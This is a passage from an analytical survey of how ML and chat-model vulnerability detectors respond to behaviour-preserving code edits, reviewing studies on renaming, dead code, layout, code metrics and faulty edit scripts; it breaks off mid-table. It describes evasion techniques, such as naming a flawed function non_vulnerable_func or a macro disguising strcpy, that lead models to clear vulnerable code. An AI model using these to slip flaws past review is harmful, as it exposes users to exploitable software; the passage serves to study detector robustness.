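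CodeBERT reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, so the 25 extra calls may also have pushed some flaws past that limit. The comparison with random dead code rules this out only if the random blocks were about as long as the inserted calls, and Rahman and colleagues do not give the length of those blocks. The renaming test avoids this problem almost entirely.

### Why the direction of the change matters

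An ordinary flip shows only that the edit affected the verdict. The verdict may have been so close to the threshold that almost any edit would have flipped it, or the edited code may have been unlike anything in the training data. Neither explanation predicts which way the verdict should move.

If detectors use variable names as cues, names from safe code should push verdicts towards safe, and names from vulnerable code should push them towards vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues always swapped in names from the opposite class, so both shifts should cause errors and lower F1. Random names should lower F1 much less, and they did. This pattern would be unlikely if verdicts changed at random.

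Counting the two directions separately would make the evidence even stronger, because one half of the prediction could account for most of the loss in F1. The experiment also had no control in which each function received common names from its own class, which should have left the verdict unchanged or made the model more confident in it.

If a detector responds to cues around the flaw, a second prediction is that repairing the flaw and leaving the cues in place should not change its verdict. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* tested this on five detectors with synthetic test programs. About 84% of the edits that removed the flaw left the "vulnerable" verdict unchanged. The detectors were therefore stable under edits that kept the flaw largely because their verdicts did not depend on it.

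### Averaging the names away

Rahman and colleagues also tried to stop detectors from using these cues. Their method, CausalVul, borrows a formula from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_M P(Y | X = x, M) · P(M)

Here x is the function, Y is the verdict and M is the set of surface features, such as names. The notation do(X = x) means that the researcher sets the code, so the original programmer's habits no longer link its names to its label. The right-hand side averages the prediction over many possible sets of surface features, weighted by how common each set is.

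In training, CausalVul pairs each function with another that has the same label and shares its suspect names. A small added classifier receives the detector's full representation of the first function and an early-layer representation of the second, which mostly reflects low-level features such as names. This is meant to make the classifier take the name cue from the second function. To judge a new function, CausalVul pairs it with 40 random training functions and averages the predictions, so the cues from the second input should largely cancel out.

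On unedited code, the best variant for each detector raised F1 by 3 to 5 points on Devign and by 2 to 3 points on Big-Vul. On functions with swapped names, the gains were 2 to 6 points on Devign and 1 to 4 on Big-Vul. The largest gain came on function calls, where UniXcoder's F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign. On Big-Vul its F1 rose only from 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.39 on unedited code. Rahman and colleagues report improvements of up to 100% on edited Big-Vul code, but the largest is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

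These gains cover only the two cues the method was built for. Training on one data set and testing on the other is a fairer test. UniXcoder trained on Big-Vul scored 0.07 on Devign without the method and 0.21 with the method's best variant, still far below the 0.63 of a detector that labels everything vulnerable.

*VISION* (2025) trains a model on pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. If a variable name such as `mode` appears in both functions of a pair, it cannot predict the label.

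### How much of the score rests on surface features

Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, used the same averaging idea to measure the problem. They fine-tuned two language models on Big-Vul, CodeT5+ and LineVul (a detector built on CodeBERT). For comparison, they also trained three smaller networks, two of which read code as a graph. They scored all of them by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on vulnerable functions and the accuracy on safe ones, so random guessing gets 50%. The method works as follows:

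1. Make nine edited versions of every test function, in three groups of increasing strength. The first group only reformats the code in the house style of Chromium, Google, LLVM or Mozilla. The second also deletes comments and replaces variable names with random letters. The third renames functions too, adds needless statements and function definitions, and writes numbers in other notations.
2. Run the detector on each version.
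3. Use a generative language model to estimate how likely each version is as real code, and turn these estimates into weights.
4. Average the detector's predictions for a function over its versions with those weights, and take the verdict from the average.
5. Compute balanced accuracy from these verdicts. Imgrund and colleagues call the result "causal accuracy".

Suppose a detector gives `print_badge` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable in its original layout and 0.3 in each of two other layouts. With equal weights, the average is 0.5, which favours neither verdict.

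| Balanced accuracy, % | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal (graph network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 94.62 | 93.09 | 63.57 |
| Google layout | 59.16 | 58.95 | 63.53 |
| Comments deleted, random variable names | 50.67 | 50.44 | 62.29 |
| Third group, basic version | 53.61 | 52.11 | 50.51 |
| Causal accuracy | 59.09 | 58.71 | 64.18 |

For the two language models, the estimate is about 37% below the original score. Only about a fifth of their apparent advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, remains. Reformatting alone accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the four house styles had almost the same effect. ReVeal's graph leaves out most of the layout, and its score hardly changed until the third group of edits.

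Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that changing names also removes real information, because programmers choose names to describe what a variable holds. Changing layout does not remove this information. Part of the estimate can also be checked against a separate set of functions from Chromium and Debian, on which LineVul scored 50%, even lower than its causal accuracy.

They suggest that layout predicts the label because projects differ in coding style and in how many vulnerable functions they contribute. The layout difference between the classes may be larger than those project differences would produce. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) reproduced LineVul's result on Big-Vul, with an F1 of 0.92, in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*. Rahman and colleagues' CodeBERT scored only 0.36 to 0.38 on the same published split. One possible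 reason is that one copy of the data kept a difference in layout between the classes and the other lost it.

Training LineVul on uniformly formatted code raised its causal accuracy to 67.46%. This version still scored 83.62% on code in its original layout but only about 68% on reformatted code. If uniform training had removed the layout cue, it should not have scored higher on the original layout.

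Al Debeyan and colleagues looked for such cues with a different method, which gives each token a share of the credit for a prediction. In 39% of LineVul's correct detections, at least one comment line counted towards the "vulnerable" verdict. They then deleted all comments and added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions to the data, and LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, so it did not need comments to score well. Credit shares can suggest which cues to test, but only an edit shows whether a cue is necessary. Deleting the comments also exposed a labelling problem. The flawed and repaired versions of 3,184 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions became identical, so they dropped those functions.

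### Size and shape of the code

Besides names, comments and layout, simple counts of code features are possible cues. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, measured how well a classifier can detect vulnerabilities from 23 such counts, including the numbers of loops, `goto` statements, pointer operations and local variables. They trained it on PrimeVul, which has 224,533 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable, and tested it on code more recent than the training data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

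| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.207 |
| 23 code metrics | 0.203 |
| PDBERT | 0.195 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 0.186 |
| LineVul | 0.185 |
| StarCoder 2 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.053 |
| Random guessing | 0.044 |

The number of local variables alone gave over 90% of the F1 score of all 23 metrics together. Equal scores don't prove that the models use the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues ran four further tests on the five fine-tuned models:

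1. They checked whether a simple linear formula could recover the metrics from a model's internal representation. It could for most metrics.
2. They added the metrics to each model's input to its final layer. F1 changed by less than 0.0014 on average, so the metrics contributed nothing new.
3. They found that the models' predictions correlate with the metrics.
4. They fetched earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and compared the change in the model's output, Δy, with the change in the metrics. A linear formula combined the 23 changes into one predicted change, Δs.

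The fourth test yields a figure for dependence:

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)²

An R² of 1 would mean that the metrics predict the size and direction of every change in the model's output exactly, and an R² of 0 would mean that they do no better than predicting the average change. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul. It was close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about seven billion parameters. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these two models use other simple features, since they do not detect flaws any better, but they did not test this.

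The fourth test uses real code changes, which often alter what the program does. A patch that adds a length check also adds an `if` statement, so a model that correctly recognised the repair would also show some dependence on the metrics. The R² values therefore do not isolate reliance on surface features.

The metrics and the names are separate cues. Renaming and reformatting leave all 23 metrics unchanged, so a detector that used only the metrics would never change its verdict under those edits. Dead code does change them. For example, the `if (0)` block in `print_badge` adds two `if` statements and a `return`. But in Rahman and colleagues' tests, random dead code barely lowered F1, while adding calls typical of the other class lowered it sharply. For their detectors, the content of the added code mattered far more than its size, at least as far as a net score like F1 can show.

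### Small and biased training sets

All these cues come from the data used for fine-tuning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found an early example in the VulDeePecker data, where 115 of the 116 arrays of 32 characters were in safe code. The VulDeePecker detector cannot use these sizes because it replaces numbers, as well as variable names, with generic tokens. It relied on other shortcuts. Brackets and commas, which are common in both safe and vulnerable code, were among the tokens that most influenced its verdicts. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear classifier that used only short runs of tokens found 96.3% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker found 81.8%.

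Such shortcuts work much better on some data sets than on others. The word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, where the best published detector reached 0.96. On DiverseVul, a newer collection from more projects, it scored 0.11, about the same as a detector that calls everything vulnerable. The best published score there was 0.48. Their reviewers confirmed only 39 of 100 sampled Big-Vul functions as vulnerable, so a detector trained on that data partly learns how its makers collected it.

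Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, tested LineVul and three other detectors on whole code bases from ten projects. F1 fell by up to 91 points. When they read through the false alarms, they found that many predictions depended on specific tokens. Part of the fall in F1 happened because vulnerable functions made up only about 0.1% of the test code, and precision drops when flaws are rarer even if the detector is unchanged.

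A prompted model has not had this fine-tuning, so it has had no chance to learn that `out1` means safe in Devign, and the results above do not show that it uses the same names as cues. GPT-4o's F1 on PrimeVul was barely above guessing, which gives no evidence either way about what its verdicts depend on. A prompted model might still respond to what a name means in ordinary language, and researchers have tested this by giving chat models code with suggestive names.

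## Renaming, dead code and whitespace tested on chat models

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the first detailed edit test on prompted models in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. They used their benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, to test eight chat models available in October 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two PaLM 2 models from Google (chat-bison and codechat-bison) and Meta's CodeLlama-34B. According to the abstract, changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Both percentages are hard to match to the detailed counts, which are more mixed. Random names rarely changed a verdict, but function names that stated the wrong answer often did.

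### Seven trivial edits and six misleading ones

SecLLMHolmes starts from 48 short, hand-written C and Python programs. They form 24 vulnerable-patched pairs and cover eight CWE classes.

The team applied seven trivial edits to 12 of these programs, producing 84 edited versions. Six of the programs concern out-of-bounds writes in C, and six concern SQL injection in Python, where user input can change the meaning of a database query. The edits, which resemble those of Risse and Böhme, were random parameter names, a random function name, unreachable code, random code in a comment, extra white space, extra line breaks and a useless extra function. Huang and colleagues later used similar edits on fine-tuned models.

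The six non-trivial edits add text that points to the wrong answer. They make 66 further versions:

- Variables get the name `buffer`, and the prompt asks about buffer overflows (12 versions).
- A repaired function gets the name `vulnerable_func` (12).
- A flawed function gets the name `non_vulnerable_func` (12).
- The program gains calls to `strcpy` and `strcat`, which often cause overflows, but uses them safely (12).
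- A flawed program gains a call to a protective function, such as `realpath` for file paths, that does not remove the flaw (9).
- A macro gives a dangerous library function a safe-looking name (9).

Two of these edits together would turn `print_badge` into this:

```c
#define STRNCPY(dest, src, n) strcpy(dest, src)

void non_vulnerable_func(const char *name, int id) {
    char buf[16];
    int row = id / 10;
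    int col = id % 10;
    STRNCPY(buf, name, sizeof(buf));
    printf("%s %d %d\n", buf, row, col);
}
```

The real `strncpy` copies no more characters than its third argument allows. The macro discards that argument, so the compiler still receives the same unchecked `strcpy` call. The extra calls to functions such as `strcpy` or `realpath` do run, so those edits keep the vulnerability label but do not strictly preserve behaviour.

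### Three prompts and two counts

Ullah and colleagues give detailed results for five of the models. Each model judged every edited program under three prompts. The standard prompt asks whether the code contains one named type of flaw. The other two were the model's best zero-shot prompt, which has no solved examples, and its best few-shot prompt, which has some. GPT-4's best zero-shot prompt tells it to act as a security expert and work through the code in four steps. Its best few-shot prompt adds examples with step-by-step reasoning. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

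GPT-4 also graded the responses. It classified each one as yes, no or no answer, and summarised the stated cause in up to 100 words. The team then compared the summary with a reference explanation it had written, using three measures: overlap in wording, similarity of the two texts' numerical representations, and GPT-4's own judgement. An explanation counted as right if it matched the reference on at least two of the three. The team checked 100 examples by hand and found that this majority vote was wrong in seven.

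For every combination of model, prompt and edit, Ullah and colleagues report the share of cases in which the verdict was right on the original program and wrong on the edited one. These are the losses, L/N in the notation used earlier. They report the same share for explanations. They do not report gains, so their figures give only a lower bound on the flip rate. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested rewrites that make code harder to read and found that some of them improved detection by removing misleading surface cues.

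| Model | Trivial edits: verdicts turned wrong (of 252) | Trivial edits: explanations turned wrong (of 252) | Non-trivial edits: verdicts turned wrong (of 198) | Non-trivial edits: explanations turned wrong (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 28 |
| chat-bison | 19 | 25 | 37 | 48 |
| codechat-bison | 8 | 24 | 40 | 46 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 11 | 12 | 42 | 48 |
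| All five | 61 of 1,260 (4.8%) | 85 (6.7%) | 163 of 990 (16.5%) | 203 (20.5%) |

CodeLlama's figures include the results for one prompt twice, because the standard prompt was also its best zero-shot prompt. Both sets have the same number of lost verdicts for every edit, but their explanation counts differ for two of the non-trivial edits. The code, prompt and temperature were the same, so part of the change in explanations comes from the model or the grader, not the edit.

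### Where the 17% comes from

GPT-4 lost 30 of 450 verdicts, or 6.7%. On the trivial edits it lost 12 of 252, all under the zero-shot prompt, and none of its 84 verdicts under the few-shot prompt. On the non-trivial edits it lost only 18 of 198, or 9.1%.

Ullah and colleagues do not state which cases the 17% covers. The closest match comes from the non-trivial edits under all three prompts, if a case counts as wrong when either the verdict or the explanation went wrong. The published counts do not show how many cases had both errors, but the number of wrong cases for each edit and prompt is at least the larger of the two counts. These minimums add up to 34 of 198 for GPT-4 (17.2%) and 52 of 198 for chat-bison (26.3%), which round to the figures in the abstract. Counting only explanations gives 16.7% for GPT-4, which also fits, but 24.2% for chat-bison, which does not.

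This reading is a reconstruction, but it also fits the abstract, which mentions library functions that only the non-trivial edits add. If it is right, in about half of the cases behind GPT-4's 17%, the verdict did not change and only the explanation went wrong. The figure would also cover only misleading edits, and it would be a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 changes its verdict after an ordinary renaming.

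### Random names and names that give an answer

The table adds up the results of the five models and three prompts for each edit.

| Edit | Verdicts turned wrong | Explanations turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameter names | 7 of 180 (4%) | 9 (5%) |
| Random function name | 8 of 180 (4%) | 13 (7%) |
| Unreachable code | 11 of 180 (6%) | 18 (10%) |
| Random code in a comment | 12 of 180 (7%) | 14 (8%) |
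| Extra white space | 9 of 180 (5%) | 11 (6%) |
| Useless extra function | 7 of 180 (4%) | 12 (7%) |
| Extra line breaks | 7 of 180 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
| Variables named `buffer` | 7 of 180 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
| Repaired function named `vulnerable_func` | 41 of 180 (23%) | 43 (24%) |
| Flawed function named `non_vulnerable_func` | 65 of 180 (36%) | 63 (35%) |
| Safe calls to `strcpy` and `strcat` | 12 of 180 (7%) | 47 (26%) |
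| Protective call that does not help | 24 of 135 (18%) | 32 (24%) |
| Safe-looking macro | 14 of 135 (10%) | 10 (7%) |

Random names turned 15 of 360 verdicts (4%) wrong, while function names that stated the wrong answer turned 106 of 360 (29%) wrong. For the three weaker models, whose results are in an appendix, random names turned 9 of 216 verdicts wrong and the misleading function names turned 67 of 216 wrong.

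The two groups of edits used different programs, which accounts for some of the gap. Half of the programs with random names were repaired versions. Many models flagged repaired code as vulnerable even before the edit, so they had few correct verdicts that renaming could change. Every program named `non_vulnerable_func` was flawed, so a model that flags most code was right about nearly all of them before the edit. But even if all 15 losses under random names came from the flawed half of the programs, the loss rate for that half would be only 8%, compared with 36% for `non_vulnerable_func`.

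These losses came from verdicts that changed to match the new names, from vulnerable to safe for `non_vulnerable_func` and from safe to vulnerable for `vulnerable_func`. The names that Rahman and colleagues swapped in were cues only because of how often they occurred in the training data, but a chat model can read `non_vulnerable_func` as ordinary English.

The name is also an extreme case, since programmers do not normally label their functions this way. The edit resembles label leakage with the labels reversed. Naming variables `buffer`, a milder hint, changed no more correct verdicts to wrong ones than random names did. Almost all of the effect came from function names, although the abstract's wording is "function or variable names".

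The library-function edits are closer to real code. GPT-4 lost five of nine verdicts under its few-shot prompt when a flawed program gained an ineffective protective call. In one example, CodeLlama-34B correctly reported a cross-site scripting flaw, where a web page includes unsafe user input. After the team added a call to Python's `escape` function that did not fix the flaw, the model called the code safe and cited that call as the reason. This mistake is more plausible than trusting a function's name, because `escape` often does prevent the flaw. A reader has to trace the data through the code to see that it fails in this program.

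Ullah and colleagues also write that all the models would call safe uses of `strcat` vulnerable, but their table supports this claim less strongly. The edit turned only 12 of 180 verdicts wrong, although models that already called the original vulnerable could not add to that number. It spoiled 47 explanations, which suggests that many responses cited the new call as the flaw or as the reason for safety, even where the verdict stayed the same.

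The trivial edits flipped some verdicts. In one case, chat-bison correctly flagged a C function that reserves four bytes for each input character, too few for an ampersand, which expands to five. After Ullah and colleagues added white space, the model replied that the buffer was large enough. This single case does not prove that the white space caused the change, since they found that chat-bison and GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to identical prompts. Each cell of their table also covers at most 12 programs.

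### Verdicts that stay the same because the answer never changes

With the standard prompt, CodeLlama-34B lost none of its 84 verdicts or explanations under the trivial edits. GPT-4 with its few-shot prompt also lost none, but the two results mean different things.

In a separate test, Ullah and colleagues ran each standard prompt ten times on a flawed and a repaired program from each of the two CWE classes that supplied the trivial edits. Under the simplest prompt, CodeLlama-34B labelled both the flawed and the repaired programs vulnerable in all ten runs. Across six prompts and two repaired programs, it gave the wrong verdict every time in ten of the twelve combinations. On all 48 hand-written programs, it got 29 right with the simplest prompt, five more than a model that always answers "vulnerable". GPT-4 got 43 right with its few-shot prompt. Its verdicts stayed the same after the trivial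 edits, and it mostly told flawed code from repaired code.

CodeLlama's apparent stability also disappeared under one non-trivial edit. With the same prompt, it lost nine of twelve correct verdicts when a flawed function was renamed `non_vulnerable_func`. The model answered "vulnerable" by default, but a sufficiently direct cue in the text could override this.

A refusal can also produce a misleading zero, because a model that gave no correct verdict before an edit has none to lose. Under few-shot prompts, codechat-bison gave no answers for out-of-bounds writes or for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The missing answers probably explain why its few-shot prompt shows no losses for the `buffer` and `strcpy` edits, which used only those two classes. They also halve the number of trivial cases in which a loss was possible.

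Newer models also lean heavily towards one answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on vulnerable-patched pairs from six benchmarks, and 61 smaller open models on one of those benchmarks. They sorted the pairs into four groups: both verdicts right, both functions flagged, both cleared, or the two verdicts reversed. The table gives results for four of the seven models on Cichoń and Dmitruk's own set of 1,000 pairs and, for comparison, a baseline that always gives the same answer.

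| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.667 |

The last row follows from simple algebra. Suppose a model ignores the code and flags any function with probability p. On a set that is half vulnerable its precision is 1/2 and its recall is p, so

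F1 = 2 × (1/2) × p / (1/2 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p).

This F1 rises steadily with p and reaches 2/3 when the model flags everything. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, but it judged both functions correctly in only one pair in nine. Across all 42 combinations of the seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs judged correctly.

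One of the six benchmarks consisted of 33 pairs from SecLLMHolmes. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 15% of them correctly, Grok 4.3 9%, GPT-5.2 6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 24%. There are too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but none did well.

A model that flags both functions of a pair has not always missed the repair, since a single function often lacks the information needed to settle the verdict. The prompt also required the verdict on the first line, before the justification. Still, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of their 68 models gave both functions of a pair the same answer more often than a model that judged each function independently would. They conclude that the verdicts depend mainly on the text the two versions share.

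They did not test behaviour-preserving edits. But a model that keeps its verdict when a patch removes the flaw will probably also keep it after small edits that leave the flaw in place, as the five fine-tuned detectors in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* mostly did.

### A larger test on models from 2024 and 2025

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the six non-trivial edits on a larger scale in *SoK*, a survey of security research on models of code. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B, and fine-tuned UniXcoder on Big-Vul for comparison.

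They drew 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each of the two languages from Big-Vul, and applied each edit wherever it fitted. That gave 1,200 edited functions for each model, compared with 66 in SecLLMHolmes:

| Edit | C functions | C++ functions |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 180 | 103 |
| Safe function named as vulnerable | 100 | 100 |
| Vulnerable function named as safe | 100 | 100 |
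| Safe calls to `strcpy` and `strcat` | 200 | 200 |
| Protective call that does not help | 22 | too few to use |
| Safe-looking macro | 95 | too few to use |

All the prompted models received the same prompt, adapted from the four-step security-expert prompt in SecLLMHolmes. It asked whether the code contained any vulnerability, whereas Ullah and colleagues had asked about one named type.

Giving functions misleading names and adding useless protective calls lowered accuracy across the models, by more than half for some. Misleading variable names and safe-looking macros mostly did not. This matches SecLLMHolmes, where function names had a much larger effect than variable names, and these results come from newer models and real functions instead of short hand-written ones.

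Wu and colleagues also found that the function names and protective calls pushed models towards the answer that the added text suggested, except for GPT-4o and UniXcoder on one of the two naming edits. Adding safe calls to `strcpy` and `strcat` moved Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini towards "vulnerable", as one would expect if a model associates those functions with overflows, but moved the other models towards "safe". Perhaps the bounds checks that came with the added calls made the whole function seem carefully written, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

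The paper's table of sample sizes lists only vulnerable functions for the edit that names safe functions as vulnerable, and only safe functions for the opposite edit. If the edits had been applied that way, the names would have matched the true labels and should have helped the models. Both edits lowered accuracy, so the two rows are probably swapped, and it is uncertain which edit GPT-4o and UniXcoder resisted.

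Wu and colleagues ranked the models by their average relative change in accuracy across the edits, calculated for each edit as (edited accuracy − original accuracy) / original accuracy.

| Model | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder (fine-tuned) | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

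Gemini had the highest F1 on unedited code among the prompted models but lost the most accuracy when the code was edited. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness needs a separate test because it is unrelated to accuracy on unedited code. I agree that it needs a separate test, but seven models are too few to show that the two measures are unrelated. The six prompted models' F1 scores on unedited code also lie between 0.61 and 0.66, a range about twice the sampling error for 400 functions, so their order is uncertain.

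Those scores are also no better than the 0.67 that a model would get on a balanced set by always answering "vulnerable". By the formula above, a model that ignored the code could get the same scores by flagging between 78% and 97% of functions. The prompted models did respond to the edits, so they were not ignoring the code, but their F1 scores are not evidence that they recognised the flaws. An early version of the prompt gave Llama 4 an F1 of 0.51, against 0.62 for the final one. Wu and colleagues treat this as an improvement in detection, but the new wording could also have led the model to answer "vulnerable" more often.

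GPT-4o's first place in the ranking has a similar weakness. In C++ its accuracy rose by 6.7% on average under the four edits that apply to both languages, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to its low accuracy on the unedited functions for one naming edit. These percentages are relative changes, so a small gain from a low base counts as a large one. A rise from 10% to 15%, for example, is +50%, while a fall from 80% to 75% is only about −6%.

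UniXcoder's F1 of about 0.85 on unedited code is well above the prompted models' scores, but it was fine-tuned on data from the same collection and could have learned surface cues that predict the label there. Fine-tuning may also explain why its F1 fell only slightly on edited code. Big-Vul probably contains few functions with names like `non_vulnerable_func`, so UniXcoder would have learned little from such names.

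In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, an agent receives a whole code base and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, so it cannot succeed by always giving the same answer. Standard edits like those in earlier robustness tests, such as renaming variables, rewriting loops and adding unreachable code, lowered the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 63.3% to 49.7%. This drop is smaller than the one under the natural-looking edits described earlier, but it occurred in a newer model on a task that required finding a real flaw.

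## Edits that were meant to preserve behaviour and did not

All of these experiments assume that the edit leaves the flaw in place. If a faulty script accidentally repairs the flaw, a detector that switches to "safe" is right, but the researchers record an error. If the script breaks the code so that it no longer compiles, there is no sensible answer to whether the code is vulnerable.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, ran into this problem when they tried to reuse other researchers' edits. They collected 28 publications with 94 different edits. Nineteen publications shared their code, seven of those could handle C or C++, and four of the seven implemented more than one edit. These four, which together supplied 39 edits, were Risse and Böhme's study, NatGen, Code-Imitator and RoPGen. The last three had been written for other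 purposes, such as disguising who wrote a program.

The team applied each of 39 edits to functions from Devign and checked up to 20 results per edit by hand. An edit failed if any of those results behaved differently from the original function. They rejected 23 edits, and none of the 16 that passed came from NatGen.

One bad function was enough to reject an edit, and some edits failed on features of Devign code that their developers had probably not met, so this does not mean that 59% of the edited programs in earlier studies were wrong. But the number is high enough that nobody should assume a published edit is sound on a new data set.

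### How an edit goes wrong

One of the faulty edits moves the declaration of a loop counter into the loop. This code is correct:

```c
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) read_row(i);
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) write_row(i);
```

The script turns it into this:

```c
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) read_row(i);
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) write_row(i);
```

The new `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop uses an undeclared variable. The edit is harmless in a function with a single loop.

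RoPGen's renaming script failed on functions that contain assembly code. The following function, written here as an illustration, uses an assembly instruction to add two numbers:

```c
int add(int a, int b) {
    __asm__("addl %1, %0" : "+r"(a) : "r"(b));
    return a;
}
```

A script that renames `a` and `b` in the C code but skips the assembly line produces this:

```c
int add(int var0, int var1) {
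    __asm__("addl %1, %0" : "+r"(a) : "r"(b));
    return var0;
}
```

Normally the compiler rejects this because `a` and `b` no longer exist. If the file has global variables with those names, the code compiles, and the function returns its first argument without adding anything.

Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, which nine of the 28 publications did, carries a less visible risk. Suppose a loop adds up some numbers and skips others:

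```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (skip[i]) continue;
    total += a[i];
}
```

A careless script moves `i++` to the end of the loop body:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (skip[i]) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

When a `for` loop is rewritten as a `while` loop with `i++` at the end of the body, `continue` skips the increment, so the program repeats the first skipped item forever. The code still compiles, and it works whenever there is nothing to skip.

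### Where the sound edits apply

Hort and colleagues applied the 16 remaining edits to the 2,732 functions in the Devign test set. They tested VulBERTa and PLBART, the only two models on the CodeXGLUE leaderboard whose developers had published a fine-tuned version. The table gives the number of functions each edit could change and the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differed from the verdict on the original function. Each flip rate is the sum of two rounded percentages from their chart, so it can be off by a point.

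| Edit | Functions changed | VulBERTa flips | PLBART flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove line breaks and tabs | 2,732 | 47% | 52% |
| Insert a comment | 2,732 | 46% | 51% |
| Insert code that never runs | 2,732 | 38% | 51% |
| Insert white space | 2,732 | 46% | 52% |
| Change how several variables are initialised | 1,697 | 46% | 53% |
| Change where local variables are initialised | 1,639 | 46% | 52% |
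| Remove comments | 1,341 | 45% | 53% |
| Introduce type aliases | 701 | 50% | 52% |
| Rewrite compound `if` conditions | 513 | 42% | 52% |
| Change the type of loop | 308 | 53% | 55% |
| Six other edits | 3 to 17 each | too few to judge | too few to judge |

Only four of the 16 edits applied to every function, and those four change only white space, comments or dead code. They account for 10,928 of the 17,199 edited copies, or 64%. The six rarest edits together made 72 copies. An average over such a collection therefore gives little information about edits to a program's structure, even though most of the 16 are of that kind.

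The rows are also hard to compare because each edit applies to a different set of functions. For example, only functions with loops can have a loop rewritten, and these may be longer or harder to judge than the rest.

### What the 49% counts

Hort and colleagues report that the edits changed the two models' predictions in 49% of cases, 25% from vulnerable to safe and 24% from safe to vulnerable. They do not define a case, but the counts in their chart show that it is one model's prediction on one edited copy. Counting this way gives 34,398 comparisons, and the published percentages then give about 25% and 24% for the two directions. A simple average over the 16 edits gives slightly different numbers. The 49% is therefore the share of these comparisons in which the prediction changed, not the share of functions whose prediction changed at least once.

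On the same test set, Risse and Böhme's edits lowered these two models' accuracy by only about two points on average. Part of the gap could arise because that is a net change, in which newly correct verdicts offset newly wrong ones. But the details of the 49% suggest that something also went wrong in the comparison.

VulBERTa called 36% of functions vulnerable both before and after the edit that inserts white space. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, both would be "vulnerable" for 0.36 × 0.36 = 13% of functions and both "safe" for 0.64 × 0.64 = 41%. The remaining 46% would be flips, 23% in each direction. These are the four percentages in the chart. The other common edits come close to the same pattern. After the insertion of dead code, for example, VulBERTa called only 12% of functions vulnerable. Independent verdicts would then flip about 39% of the time, and the chart shows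 38%.

White space should also have had almost no effect on this model. Hanif and Maffeis (2022), in *VulBERTa*, describe how it reads code. A script deletes the comments, and then Clang, a C compiler, splits the rest into symbols. Extra spaces between symbols disappear at that step, so the model receives the same input as before and should return the same verdict. (Comments are a less certain case. Risse and Böhme's version of VulBERTa lost accuracy when they inserted training code as a comment, so comments probably reached the model in their experiment.)

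The simplest explanation is that the team compared verdicts on edited functions with verdicts on different original functions, for instance because two lists were in different orders. That would leave the share of "vulnerable" verdicts unchanged and reduce agreement to chance, as in the chart. This is an inference from the published percentages, and someone could test it with the results Hort and colleagues have shared online. Until then, the 49% is poor evidence of how often sound edits flip a verdict.

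### Voting over edited copies

The team's real aim was to improve the detectors. If a model classifies a function as safe but five edited copies as vulnerable, the majority may be right. They combined the verdicts on the original and its copies by majority vote, by averaging the predicted probabilities, and by a weighted sum with weights fitted on separate validation data.

| Accuracy, % | VulBERTa | PLBART |
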